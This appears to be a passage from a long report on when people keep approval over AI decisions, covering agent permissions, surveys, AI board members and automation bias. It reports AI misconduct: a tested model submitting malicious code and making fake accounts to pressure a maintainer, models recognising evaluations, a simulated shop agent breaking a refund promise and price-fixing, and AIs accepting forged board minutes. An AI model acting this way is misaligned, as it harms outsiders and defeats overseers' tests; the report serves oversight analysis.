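The restraint is therefore likely to be weakest in countries with few weapons, no submarines at sea and a leader who fears dying in the first minutes of a war. Such countries might see an automatic response as the only way to deter an attack. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system, although it doesn't specify whether software or officers would carry it out.

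## AI agents inside companies: which actions need approval

Companies sort an AI agent's actions by kind into those it may take alone, those it must ask about, and those it can't take at all. They do this because an agent with access to a company's email, code and payment system can do thousands of different things, and nobody can list them all beforehand. Commanders of an air defence battery, by contrast, can decide in advance which actions need a person's approval because the battery can do only a few things.

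### How a company limits an agent

The language model inside an agent can act only by writing a request to use a tool, for example to open a file, run a command or send an email. An ordinary program receives the request and can carry it out, refuse it, or hold it until a person answers. The company's settings apply at this point, outside the model, so they still work if the model misinterprets its instructions or follows instructions that someone has hidden in an email. Barton and colleagues recommended setting limits on trading agents at the same point.

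The most restrictive common setting is read-only access. The agent gets a login that can open records but not change them, so it can't delete the customer database even if it goes wrong. It could still leak the database if it also has a tool for sending messages, so the company has to consider permissions in combination.

A company usually lets an agent take harmless actions, such as searching files, without approval and blocks a few dangerous ones. The agent must ask a person to approve the rest. Many coding agents also let the user approve a type of command for a whole session or turn off approval requests.

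Spending caps limit either the money an agent may pay out or the computing it may use. Companies often measure computing in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG reported in September 2026 that 43% of the organizations it surveyed enforced budgets for tokens or computing. The figure for usage budgets was 36% in KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026). A budget limits spending much more effectively if software stops the agent at the limit than if someone reads about the overrun later. According to Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026), most organizations would need several business days or longer to pause AI use that had gone over its approved cost. Someone at these firms presumably has the authority to stop it, but the spending continues until the pause takes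 effect.

A company can also give the agent a test environment, which is a copy of the real system where mistakes don't reach customers. When the agent moves to the real system, employees can check a sample of its completed actions. These checks and any repairs depend on logs, which automatically record what the agent did. Logs don't prevent mistakes, but employees need them to find out which change caused a problem when the agent has made, for example, 5,000 of them.

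### Changing live software and paying a supplier

Suppose customers can't log in to a company's app, and an agent has the job of fixing the fault. Elsewhere in the company, another agent is handling a supplier's invoice for €8,000. A careful company might set up the two tasks like this:

| Stage | Fixing the app | Paying the invoice | Must a person approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out | Reads the error reports and the code | Reads the invoice, the order and the delivery note | No, because access is read-only |
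| Preparing | Writes a fix in a copy of the code | Drafts the payment | No |
| Checking | Runs tests in a test environment | Compares the price, quantity and bank details with the company's records | Only if a check fails |
| Acting | Releases the fix to customers | Sends the money | Yes |
| Following up | Watches for new errors | Records the payment | No, but someone later checks a sample |

Approval adds little before an agent acts, because the company can still easily discard the agent's work. When the agent is ready to act, the value of approval depends on how easily the company can undo the action. Suppose an agent has written a small fix for the company's login software. The company can release the fix to 1% of customers first, and software can restore the old version within minutes if more logins fail. The company might reasonably let the agent release small fixes like this without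 asking. But if the fix also deletes old customer records, restoring the code won't bring them back. The deletion deserves separate approval even if it is a single line in a long and otherwise harmless change.

A bank transfer is hard to recall, so a company might let the agent pay only invoices under €500 from known suppliers and have an employee approve larger ones. The board may set the approval limits for the largest payments. The company also needs a cap on the agent's daily total, such as €5,000, because without one the agent could make 200 wrong payments of €499 in a day and lose nearly €100,000.

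A person should approve any change to a supplier's bank details, whatever the payment amount, because fraudsters often send convincing invoices with a new account number. The approver should confirm the change by phoning the supplier on a number the company already has, not one printed on the invoice. Companies commonly stop one employee from both adding a supplier and paying it, and they have the same reason to separate those permissions between agents.

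### What firms say they keep

Surveys are the main evidence about which AI agent actions need approval in companies in general, but they are fairly weak evidence. Several come from consultancies or the trade press, respondents describe their own organizations, and different people answer each time.

Britain's financial regulators provide the best-documented figures. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey that the bank ran with the FCA. The two regulators published a new edition under the same title on 26 October 2026 (Bank of England, 2026), and DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) summarizes the new results. KPMG first asked American executives about prohibited decisions in its *AI Quarterly Q1 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026). EY (2026) released its first survey on trust in AI agents on 3 December, and EconoTimes'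 *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) covers the details. Plumb's *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026) reports on two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat.

| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and FCA, November 2024 | 118 UK financial firms | AI uses with "fully autonomous decision-making" | 2% of uses |
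| The same regulators, October 2026, in DIGIT | 105 UK financial firms | Firms with agents that start and carry out actions with limited human involvement in real time | 2% of firms |
| KPMG, March 2026 | Business leaders | Firms that have identified high-risk uses where agents may not decide alone | 43% |
| KPMG, September 2026 | Business leaders | Firms that have defined high-risk scenarios where autonomous decisions are prohibited | 49% |
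| VentureBeat, July and August 2026, in Plumb | Readers and panel members, 140 of them in August | Firms with agents that let some changes to live systems through on automated checks alone, or are building towards this within a year | 75%, then 56% |
| EY and Oxford Economics, December 2026, in EconoTimes | 1,754 senior business and government leaders | Organizations whose agents can make or approve material business decisions | 41% |

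The two British figures of 2% are not directly comparable, because the regulators counted uses of AI in 2024 and firms in 2026. The 2026 figure also represents only about two firms. In the 2026 survey, 80% of firms used agents to support decisions. 46% had agents that act within predefined rules, about twice the 22% that had agents needing a person's approval for certain actions. No more than 9% used agents, or expected to within the next year, to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers.

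JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater also don't let AI decide trades on its own, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. The restriction presumably applies to newer AI systems that would choose what to buy, not to older trading algorithms.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, CIO Dive reported. That is about 58% of all firms, which isn't so far from the regulators' figure of 46% for British firms whose agents act within rules. Much of the apparent gap may come from how each survey defines autonomy.

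The rise from 43% to 49% in KPMG's surveys is also hard to interpret. KPMG presented the March figure as part of how firms would manage agents' risks over the next 6 to 12 months, whereas the September figure describes scenarios that firms had already defined. If each survey had about 200 respondents, as the one in between did, chance could easily produce a six-point gap. Either way, about half of these organizations had not reported making such a list. The most common way of managing agents was looser than approval for each action. In this approach, reported by 57% of leaders in March and 52% in the next survey, a person validates an agent's outputs but doesn't oversee every action or decision.

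EY's survey found less use of agents where the stakes were higher. While 83% of respondents used agents for lower-risk internal work and 60% for tasks involving customers, only 21% of organizations let agents start financial transactions, and 19% let them sign and execute contracts. The 41% figure for material decisions is harder to interpret because it counts an organization that lets an agent approve one such decision a year the same as one that lets agents make them daily, and because respondents may define "material" differently.

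VentureBeat's results changed the most. In August, 32% of firms with agents already allowed specific low-risk agents or changes without human review, and another 24% were building towards it. The share that expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42% in a month. Both groups of respondents were self-selected, and more of the August group made the final decisions on buying AI. Plumb points out that the fall in trust also appears among those decision-makers alone, from 88% to 61%. But the share using OpenAI's tools for testing agents rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies seldom adopt a tool that fast, so the August respondents probably worked at rather different firms from the previous month's, which may partly explain the fall in trust.

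A firm that dropped human approval would rely instead on the automated tests it runs before releasing AI systems, and it would have some reason for caution. Of the respondents whose organizations run such tests, 61% had seen at least one system pass them and then cause a failure that affected customers within the previous year.

Managers also seem torn between speed and control. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue. More than half said their teams' AI systems could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval. Eighty-seven percent wanted AI projects to get permission faster, and most of them also wanted better ways to approve, monitor and control AI.

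### Do better controls make firms delegate more?

EY found that organizations with better controls over their AI agents were more willing to let them handle financial transactions and regulatory filings without prior approval. About 6% of organizations, or roughly 105, had monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their agents. Of these, 54% were willing to allow this for financial transactions, compared with 33% of the others. For regulatory filings, 46% were willing, compared with 24% of the others. This is what we would expect if firms keep decisions because they doubt they could catch and undo an agent's mistakes.

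This is one of the few survey findings that bear directly on controllability, but it is only a correlation. Firms that are enthusiastic about AI may both buy more controls and delegate more, and EY has a commercial interest in companies wanting such controls. Accuracy also matters to firms, since 55% of respondents listed reliability or judgment among their three main obstacles.

Most firms still need much better controls on AI agents. In EY's survey, 65% said they could immediately halt an agent or cancel its access, a basic control that about a third did not report having. In the past year, 99% had at least one problem or near miss with an agent that required someone to intervene or fix something. EY didn't assess how serious these were, so the figure could include many trivial faults.

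### What people do when the agent asks

Managers may not know what their employees approve. Anthropic (2026), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, examined how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent take every action without their approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work the agent does between one user message and the next), compared with 5% for new users.

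These users seem to have moved from approving actions beforehand to interrupting the agent when needed. That is sensible when the agent works on a copy of the code, because the user can discard a bad change. It suits payments less well, because the user may interrupt only after the money has gone. The figures also don't measure how many mistakes went unnoticed, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start.

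On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it. This could save a company's reviewers a lot of time, provided that the agent recognizes when it is unsure, since it won't ask when it is confident but wrong.

Anthropic also had a Claude model classify the actions of agents that customers had built with its technology, and the model classified only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take eight irreversible ones. If only those eight needed approval, an employee would have time to read each one properly. The classification is rough, and a thousand reversible mistakes can still be expensive to clean up, but firms may be able to drop most approvals without giving up much control.

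Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). That figure measures how often agents needed help, not how often the company chose to keep a decision for humans. An engineer who helps a stuck agent is there because it couldn't finish alone. Someone may also have had to approve the other 12% of changes before release, even though the agent needed no help with them. As agents improve, they should need less help, but a rule requiring approval would stay until the company changed it. At some firms, review is already falling behind what agents produce.

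### Utah loosens approval in stages

A pilot scheme in Utah shows how an organization can plan the change in advance. Since 5 October 2026, an AI from the company Nolla Health has been able to issue new prescriptions for acne there without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The state had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications. Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, and the physician's part changes as the number of patients grows:

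| Patients | What the physician does | Can the physician stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it? |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | Yes |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the decisions afterwards | No, but can correct it soon after |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | No, and most prescriptions get no review |

Human control drops most after the 100th patient, when the AI's decisions take effect before a physician sees them. The short list of treatments it can prescribe makes this easier to accept, because a patient can stop using a cream that irritates the skin, and the AI can't prescribe anything outside the list even when its confidence is high.

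The weekly sample can take weeks to catch an error. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a week, 1% of them are wrong, and a physician checks 20 at random. In any one week, the sample has only an 18% chance of including a wrong one. On average, the physician would take between five and six weeks to find the first, and by then about 55 patients would have received a wrong prescription. The physician would do better to also check cases that are unusual or where the AI was least certain.

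### Does a good record justify release?

Companies and hospitals give independence to people with good records. Many executives would say that no record is good enough for an AI to get the same independence. In an earlier American survey by EY, 89% of senior leaders said that built-in human intervention would always be crucial. But when a hospital withholds independence from an AI with a good record, patients wait longer, and physicians spend time on routine cases that they could spend on difficult ones.

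Even a record with no mistakes leaves some uncertainty about how often an AI makes them. If physicians find no mistakes in an AI's first 100 prescriptions, its error rate could still be 3%, since a system with that rate would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 100 cases. After 500 prescriptions without a mistake, the equivalent rate is 0.6%. Rare dangers are even easier to miss. A serious reaction that affects one patient in 2,000 has a 78% chance of not appearing among the first 500.

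These limits are probably tolerable for creams, but they aren't for an action that could ruin a company. To show with the same confidence that an agent goes wrong less than once in 10,000 times, a firm would need about 30,000 cases without an error, and few firms make 30,000 very large payments. An agent's record can therefore justify letting it act without approval much sooner for frequent, low-stakes decisions than for rare, high-stakes ones.

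The company must also record how often the agent is right before anyone corrects it. If a physician corrects four of an AI's first 100 prescriptions, all 100 patients get suitable treatment, so the results look perfect even though the AI was right only 96 times. The AI's uncorrected record is what matters once the physician stops approving each prescription. Employees who approve an agent's work should therefore log every change they make, including small ones.

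A record of good decisions is evidence mainly about the version of the system and the kind of case it came from. If a company replaces the model after 500 good decisions, or moves the agent from small invoices to large contracts, it has much less evidence about how the agent will perform. It could run the new version under the old approval rule for a while, though it might not need to rebuild the whole record if the change is small. A run of errors should also bring back the approval requirement, as heavy losses would for the trading agent in AllPath.

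### When an agent behaves differently under test

Companies that let an agent act without approval because of its track record are assuming that it will keep behaving as it did while people were watching. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, produced evidence that makes that assumption less certain.

In a July test by the UK AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It had given the model internet access and run the test without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, so the incident doesn't show how the model would behave in a normal company. Anthropic (2026) nevertheless called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*. The incident also illustrates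 that a test environment protects outsiders only if the agent can't act outside it.

The institute then replayed the scenario in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when researchers asked it separately, the model often said such an attack would be harmful. A company therefore learns little about what an agent will do by asking it what is right. Newer Claude models attacked less often, which is encouraging, but they also said more often that they were being tested.

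*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. A good test result could mean that a model behaved well because it recognized the test. It could also mean that the model acts the same way whatever it suspects, or that it suspects a test everywhere and so behaves well everywhere. A company can't tell from the result alone which explanation is right.

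This weakens the case for release most where a firm relies on tests or a closely supervised trial, and much less where it relies on limits outside the model. A read-only login or a daily payment cap doesn't depend on what the agent believes about its situation. A firm can also compare logs of similar tasks from before and after it relaxed approval to see whether the agent has started doing things it didn't do when someone had to approve them.

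## Boards and chief executives: choosing the company's direction

The authority to let an agent pay invoices of up to €500 ultimately comes from the board of directors, which the owners elect to oversee the business and which appoints the chief executive. Boards and chief executives delegate most decisions, but they usually still choose the strategy, decide whether to buy or sell whole businesses, make senior appointments, approve very large spending, and set the limits within which everyone else decides.

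### Who may approve what

Companies write those limits down in a *delegation-of-authority schedule*, a table of who may commit the company to what. A manufacturer with annual sales of €500 million might use one like this invented example:

| Commitment | Department head | Finance director | Chief executive | Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending within the budget | Up to €50,000 | Up to €500,000 | Up to €5 million | Above €5 million |
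| Spending outside the budget | None | Up to €50,000 | Up to €500,000 | Above €500,000 |
| Buying another company | None | None | Up to €1 million | Above €1 million |
| Appointments | Own staff | Own staff | Senior managers | Chief executive |
| Changes to this schedule | None | None | None | All |

A department head who wants a €300,000 machine needs the finance director's approval if the machine is in the budget and the chief executive's if it isn't. Companies usually apply approval limits to the whole value of a contract, so a five-year lease at €2 million a year counts as €10 million and goes to the board. Otherwise managers could avoid the limits by splitting a large commitment into small ones.

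With a schedule like this, a board can control a company while seeing very few of its decisions. If the manufacturer makes 20,000 purchases a year and 15 of them exceed €5 million, software could approve the other 19,985 without taking any decisions away from the board. The last row matters most, because anyone who can change the limits can gradually change who makes every other decision.

### What company law requires

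Delaware, where most of the largest American companies are incorporated, requires every corporate director to be a human being. Under its law, the board directs the company's business and must approve a merger agreement before shareholders vote on it. Directors can delegate daily management to executives, who can use software for much of it, but the directors must still supervise.

Directors must also use their own judgment. Britain's Companies Act 2006 lists this as a separate duty, while Delaware's courts enforce something similar through directors' duties of care and loyalty. The best-known Delaware case concerns Trans Union, a railcar leasing company whose board agreed to sell it in 1980 after a two-hour meeting. The directors had heard a 20-minute talk from the chief executive and had not read the merger agreement. In 1985 the state's Supreme Court held that they had been grossly negligent,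 although the price was well above the shares' market price.

Delaware law protects a director who relies in good faith on a report from an executive, an employee or another person, if the director reasonably believes that the matter is within that person's expertise and the company chose the adviser with reasonable care. A program probably isn't a "person" in this sense, so a director is likely to be safer relying on a finance director who has used and checked an AI's analysis than on the analysis alone. But the protection requires only reasonable reliance, and a board that reads excellent AI reports and always follows them may break no rule. The law guarantees that people have formal authority over the company's direction, but does much less to ensure that they have real authority.

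### An AI director in Kazakhstan

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's state holding company, controls much of the country's oil, uranium, rail and electricity. Its announcement *First in the Region* (2025) presented SKAI, a system built on a Kazakh language model, as an independent board member with voting rights. SKAI analyses the company's rules and the board's decisions since 2008.

According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, SKAI was elected on 26 September 2025 and took part in six of the seven board meetings held in the rest of that year. Only five of the board's 21 meetings in 2025 were in person. In the other 16, members voted without attending, normally by ballot. Since SKAI took part in six meetings, at least one must have been an absentee vote.

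That makes a lawyer's objection important in practice. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, points out that Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies also requires directors to be natural persons and forbids them to delegate their work. SKAI needs people to sign its ballots, upload the documents and configure the system, which a court might treat as delegation. The fund told a shareholders' association that a special law lets its owner, the government, elect the board. Ospanov answers that this law doesn't change who is eligible to be a director. He advises investors to get written assurances of compensation in case a court overturns a decision in which SKAI took part.

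SKAI's vote gives it little power because it is one of eight members, so its vote can matter only when the seven people are almost evenly divided. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana, a Central Asian news agency, that people would write SKAI's instructions and that the public would never learn how. Whoever writes them could have more influence over the vote than SKAI's model does. The fund has published SKAI's attendance, which doesn't show whether SKAI has ever changed a decision.

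The government also kept the largest decisions from the board. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, the government approves the fund's strategy, chooses the board and appoints the chief executive, and the prime minister chairs the board. The government appointed SKAI as an additional member as a pilot, and the fund still listed it in August 2026. On 1 December 2026, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev called the fund "a symbol of economic inefficiency" and gave officials a month to propose reforms, as Smolina (2026) reports in *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*. The government clearly did not leave the fund's direction to a board with an AI on it, but the president's criticism isn't good evidence that SKAI failed, since his complaints go back many years.

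### An AI observer in Abu Dhabi

International Holding Company (IHC), the largest listed company in the United Arab Emirates, made an AI system called Aiden Insight a non-voting observer on its board in February 2024. According to IHC, the system analyses data, assesses risks and monitors compliance. It first attended a board meeting on 6 May 2024.

After a board meeting that November, IHC (2024) reported that Aiden had recommended giving priority to collecting money owed to the company, improving corporate governance and adopting AI faster across departments. These are sensible recommendations that a good finance team might also make. According to Middle East AI News' *IHC confirms AI board observer as strategic cornerstone*, a second version of Aiden attended the meeting on results for the first quarter of 2025, when revenue was up 41%. That growth is very weak evidence that Aiden helped,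 because IHC's revenue was already growing quickly before Aiden could have had much effect, and nearly everything public about Aiden's work comes from the company.

The two appointments are more alike than the titles "director" and "observer" suggest. Each AI prepares analysis for people who then decide, and each company has a dominant owner who can replace the board. IHC's arrangement is legally simple because its directors can use or ignore Aiden's advice, and nobody has to work out whether a vote was valid.

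### When an AI runs the business

Better evidence about how AI makes business decisions comes from small experiments. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a Claude model run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves, and the model could hire them for other physical work. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. The model sold metal cubes at a loss, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and ignored a customer who offered $100 for drinks that cost about $15.

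In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave them better tools and added a second AI as chief executive. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. The AI chief executive probably contributed little to this, because it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic found more benefit in fixed procedures, such as making the shopkeeper check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

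The Wall Street Journal tried a version of the shop in its newsroom in late 2025 and lost more than $1,000. Reporters showed the AI a set of forged minutes from a board meeting at which the directors had supposedly suspended the AI chief executive's authority and stopped all profit-making. The two AIs eventually accepted this, and everything in the shop became free. A human manager could also be fooled, but would probably know who the directors were and could call one to check.

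In 2026 Andon Labs gave an AI agent its own shop in San Francisco, with a three-year lease. The agent chose the goods and recruited staff, but Andon Labs remained the staff's legal employer and guaranteed their wages. People kept the obligations where a failure by the agent would do the most harm.

Simulations allow much longer tests. In 2024, researchers at Cambridge had 344 people and OpenAI's GPT-4o, now a very old model, each run a simulated car company. The model did better on most measures, including profit, but the simulated board dismissed it sooner than the best human players because it left too little slack in its plans and coped badly with sudden shocks such as a pandemic. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated vending business for Andon Labs and turned $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year. It was instructed to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance. It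 promised a customer a refund and didn't pay it, and in a version with competitors it organized price-fixing. It may have detected that the business was simulated, so it might behave better in a real company.

The experiments show that models have become better at running a small business towards a goal someone else has set. This resembles a manager's job more than a board's, because none of these AIs chose its own purpose, raised money from investors or decided whether the business should exist.

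### Disagreement about the goal

A company can't choose its direction by prediction alone. Suppose an AI forecasts that closing a factory would raise profit by €20 million a year and eliminate 400 jobs in the town where the company began. Two directors could both believe the forecast and still vote differently because they disagree about how much the jobs should count. A more accurate forecast would settle arguments about the €20 million but wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

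Settling the company's goal once and letting an AI pursue it would work better if owners could state their goals completely. The vending model had a clear goal, but its instructions did not tell it not to cheat customers, though the people who wrote them presumably cared about that. Owners often discover what they want only when they see a particular proposal. A capable AI could reduce the number of questions that reach the board by asking owners about difficult cases or learning from their past decisions. The disagreement is therefore a good reason for people to keep choices about the goal, but a much weaker reason for them to keep choices such as which of two similar suppliers to buy from.

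### Too few decisions to learn from

Strategic decisions, like a bank's largest loans, are too rare to produce much evidence about who makes them well. Suppose half of a company's acquisitions normally succeed and an AI could raise this to 60%. The company would need nearly 200 acquisitions to have an 80% chance of confirming the improvement by the usual statistical standard. At one acquisition a year, that would take almost two centuries, and each result might take five years to become clear.

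Slow feedback makes it hard to judge both AI and experienced executives, though boards sometimes treat it as a reason to trust the executives. A chief executive with four successful acquisitions may have been lucky. An AI could at least be tested on hundreds of past deals, although it may have read how they turned out, and many companies could pool their results from using it. Slow feedback justifies caution about handing over strategy, such as comparing the AI's recommendations with the board's for several years, but it doesn't show that the board makes better decisions.

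### Someone to answer to the owners

Owners can question directors, vote them out and sue them. They can also stop using an AI, probably more cheaply than they can dismiss a chief executive, but they can't make it fear for its reputation or hold it liable for its mistakes. According to Smolina, Kazakhstan's authorities detained Samruk-Kazyna's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, on 11 November 2026 on suspicion of a corruption-related offence, but they have no equivalent power over SKAI.

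Personal liability is a weaker threat to directors than it may seem. After the Trans Union case, Delaware changed its law to let companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness. Most large companies have done so, and insurance covers much of the remaining liability. Directors still risk their positions and reputations, which may be enough to make them careful. Holding directors accountable would remain a reason to leave decisions to them however accurate the AI became, but it requires only that a person take responsibility, and a director could do that for a decision she would never have reached herself.

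### Directors deciding about directors

Directors and chief executives have an obvious interest in concluding that their own work needs a human, since their jobs bring good pay, status and influence. They also decide how far the company automates. A vendor manager at Amazon could not veto Hands off the Wheel, but a chief executive can usually stop a proposal to automate the chief executive's job before anyone else sees it. Aiden and SKAI did not threaten directors' jobs, since Aiden had no vote and SKAI arrived just after a human member had left.

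Self-interest doesn't fully explain which decisions boards keep. American boards commonly approve the total amount of a share buyback and then let a broker buy the shares according to a formula fixed in advance. They seem willing to give up decisions when the goal is clear and the amount is capped. A shareholder who suspects self-interest could ask the board which of its remaining decisions meet those conditions, and why people still make them.

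### The argument over superintelligent AI

In November 2026, the leaders of AI companies argued over a much larger transfer of authority, to superintelligent systems that would far surpass people. The public dispute began on 25 November with an Axios report by Mills (2026), *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. The report cited people familiar with internal discussions, and described a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will hand authority to such systems, and in many cases should, if this can be done safely. Their reasoning resembles the case for self-driving cars, in that once an AI prevents deaths better than any person, refusing to let it decide would lead to more deaths.

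The report linked this view to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and in a 2024 essay he had raised the possibility of AI systems distributing economic resources. Mills also noted that Amodei had said people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson said that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, opposed any "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted people to have agency over the future, though neither named Anthropic.

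Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, as Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He opposes AI governing people, but said that giving it more independence in tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software could save many lives. He also said it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, to protect jobs or to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems on its own. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he accused rival AI leaders of "vibes-based" positioning. Constantin (2026) writes in *Amodei says he does not want to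 ‘surrender human free will’* that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him. Axios stood by its report.

The two accounts conflict less than the headlines did. The remarks that Axios quoted mostly concern particular kinds of decision, and "surrendering free will" is much stronger than any of them. But as The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) observed, Amodei's reply did not address those remarks. An AI that distributed a society's resources would also be hard to describe as completing a task. Anthropic's rivals want the same customers and public approval, which is a reason to judge their objections on their merits.

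A company's direction falls between Amodei's two categories, tasks and government. Choosing where to build a factory looks like a task to the shareholders, who want a return, but more like government to the town that depends on the factory.

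## Does human review give people control?

A person with the final say over a decision controls it only if they can recognize a mistake in time to act on it. The chance of that varies greatly from case to case, yet organizations often present the final say itself as proof that someone is in control.

| Decision that people keep | Main reason given | How fast errors spread | Can anyone reverse them? | Can the person detect them? |
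|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a shop's price | Managers know the products | Over days | Yes, usually within a week | Sometimes, mostly for new products |
| Choosing whom to hire | Managers can judge people | One job at a time, unless many sites share a faulty test | Partly | Rarely, since nobody sees how rejected applicants would have done |
| Dismissing a platform worker | The worker's claim to a hearing, and the law | One account at a time, or thousands if a rule is wrong | The account yes, the lost income only with compensation | Often, if the reviewer asks the worker |
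| Stopping trading software | Losses could ruin the firm | Within seconds | No | Usually too late to prevent a large loss |
| Making a very large loan | One default would be very expensive | Over months or years | Hardly | Sometimes, with separate knowledge of the borrower |
| Firing at an incoming missile | It may be a friendly aircraft | Within seconds | No | Rarely, without outside information |
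| Bombing a building | Civilians may be inside | Within minutes of approval | No | Yes, if someone checks recent sources |
| Launching nuclear weapons | A mistake could start a nuclear war | Within minutes | No | Perhaps, by comparing separate sensors |
| Letting an AI agent pay a supplier | The money is hard to recover | Within minutes | Seldom | Usually, by checking with the supplier |
| Choosing a company's strategy | Directors answer to the owners | Over years | Only at great cost | Hardly, because similar decisions are so rare |

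Controllability best explains why people keep the decisions in trading, air defence, very large loans and agents' payments, where a mistake does most of its damage before anyone can undo it. Retailers and hiring managers mostly keep decisions because they claim to have information that the system lacks. The law keeps people involved in dismissals and in appeals against refused loans. Legitimacy, meaning who has the right to decide, matters most for boards and for a national leader's power to launch nuclear weapons. Status probably explains some of the decisions that buyers and directors keep.

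Human review is least likely to give people control over fast, irreversible decisions, where they need it most. Knight's staff and the Patriot crews had the authority to intervene but too little time or information to use it well. Most research on human review concerns slower decisions, which should suit reviewers better, but even there the results are often poor.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it properly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a review, distinguishes two resulting errors. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite having evidence against it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt, as when a fraud analyst never opens a file that the software didn't flag.

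*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists each rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

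| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The figures somewhat overstate the harm because they compare bad advice with good advice, not with no advice. But in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, summarized in the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, accuracy was lower with wrong AI advice than with no AI advice. The review also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check, and that giving the AI's reasons doesn't reliably help and can increase trust in wrong answers.

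### Monitors who corrected the wrong predictions

Reviewers who intervene may do so in the wrong places. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how 20 American high school students had ranked in a national maths test. Participants chose to get help from either a statistical model or another person. They knew both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and the researchers made sure the two gave nearly identical predictions. A randomly selected 108 participants had to submit the prediction they received, while the other 184 could change it first. All participants earned more for being accurate.

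The people who could change the predictions had a slightly higher average error, 18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4. They changed 63% of the predictions, so they weren't simply approving them. But they changed only 60% of the worst quarter, those off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of the rest. When they did change one of the worst predictions, they moved it by 9.6 percentiles, compared with 11.3 for the others.

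This is less surprising than it sounds, because the monitors saw the same nine facts about each student as the model did. The model's predictions were badly wrong when students had done much better or worse than those facts suggested, and the monitors couldn't see which students those were. Nobody told the monitors how well they were doing, either. The experiment therefore applies fairly well to a clerk who rereads the file the software used, but poorly to reviewers who have their own sources.

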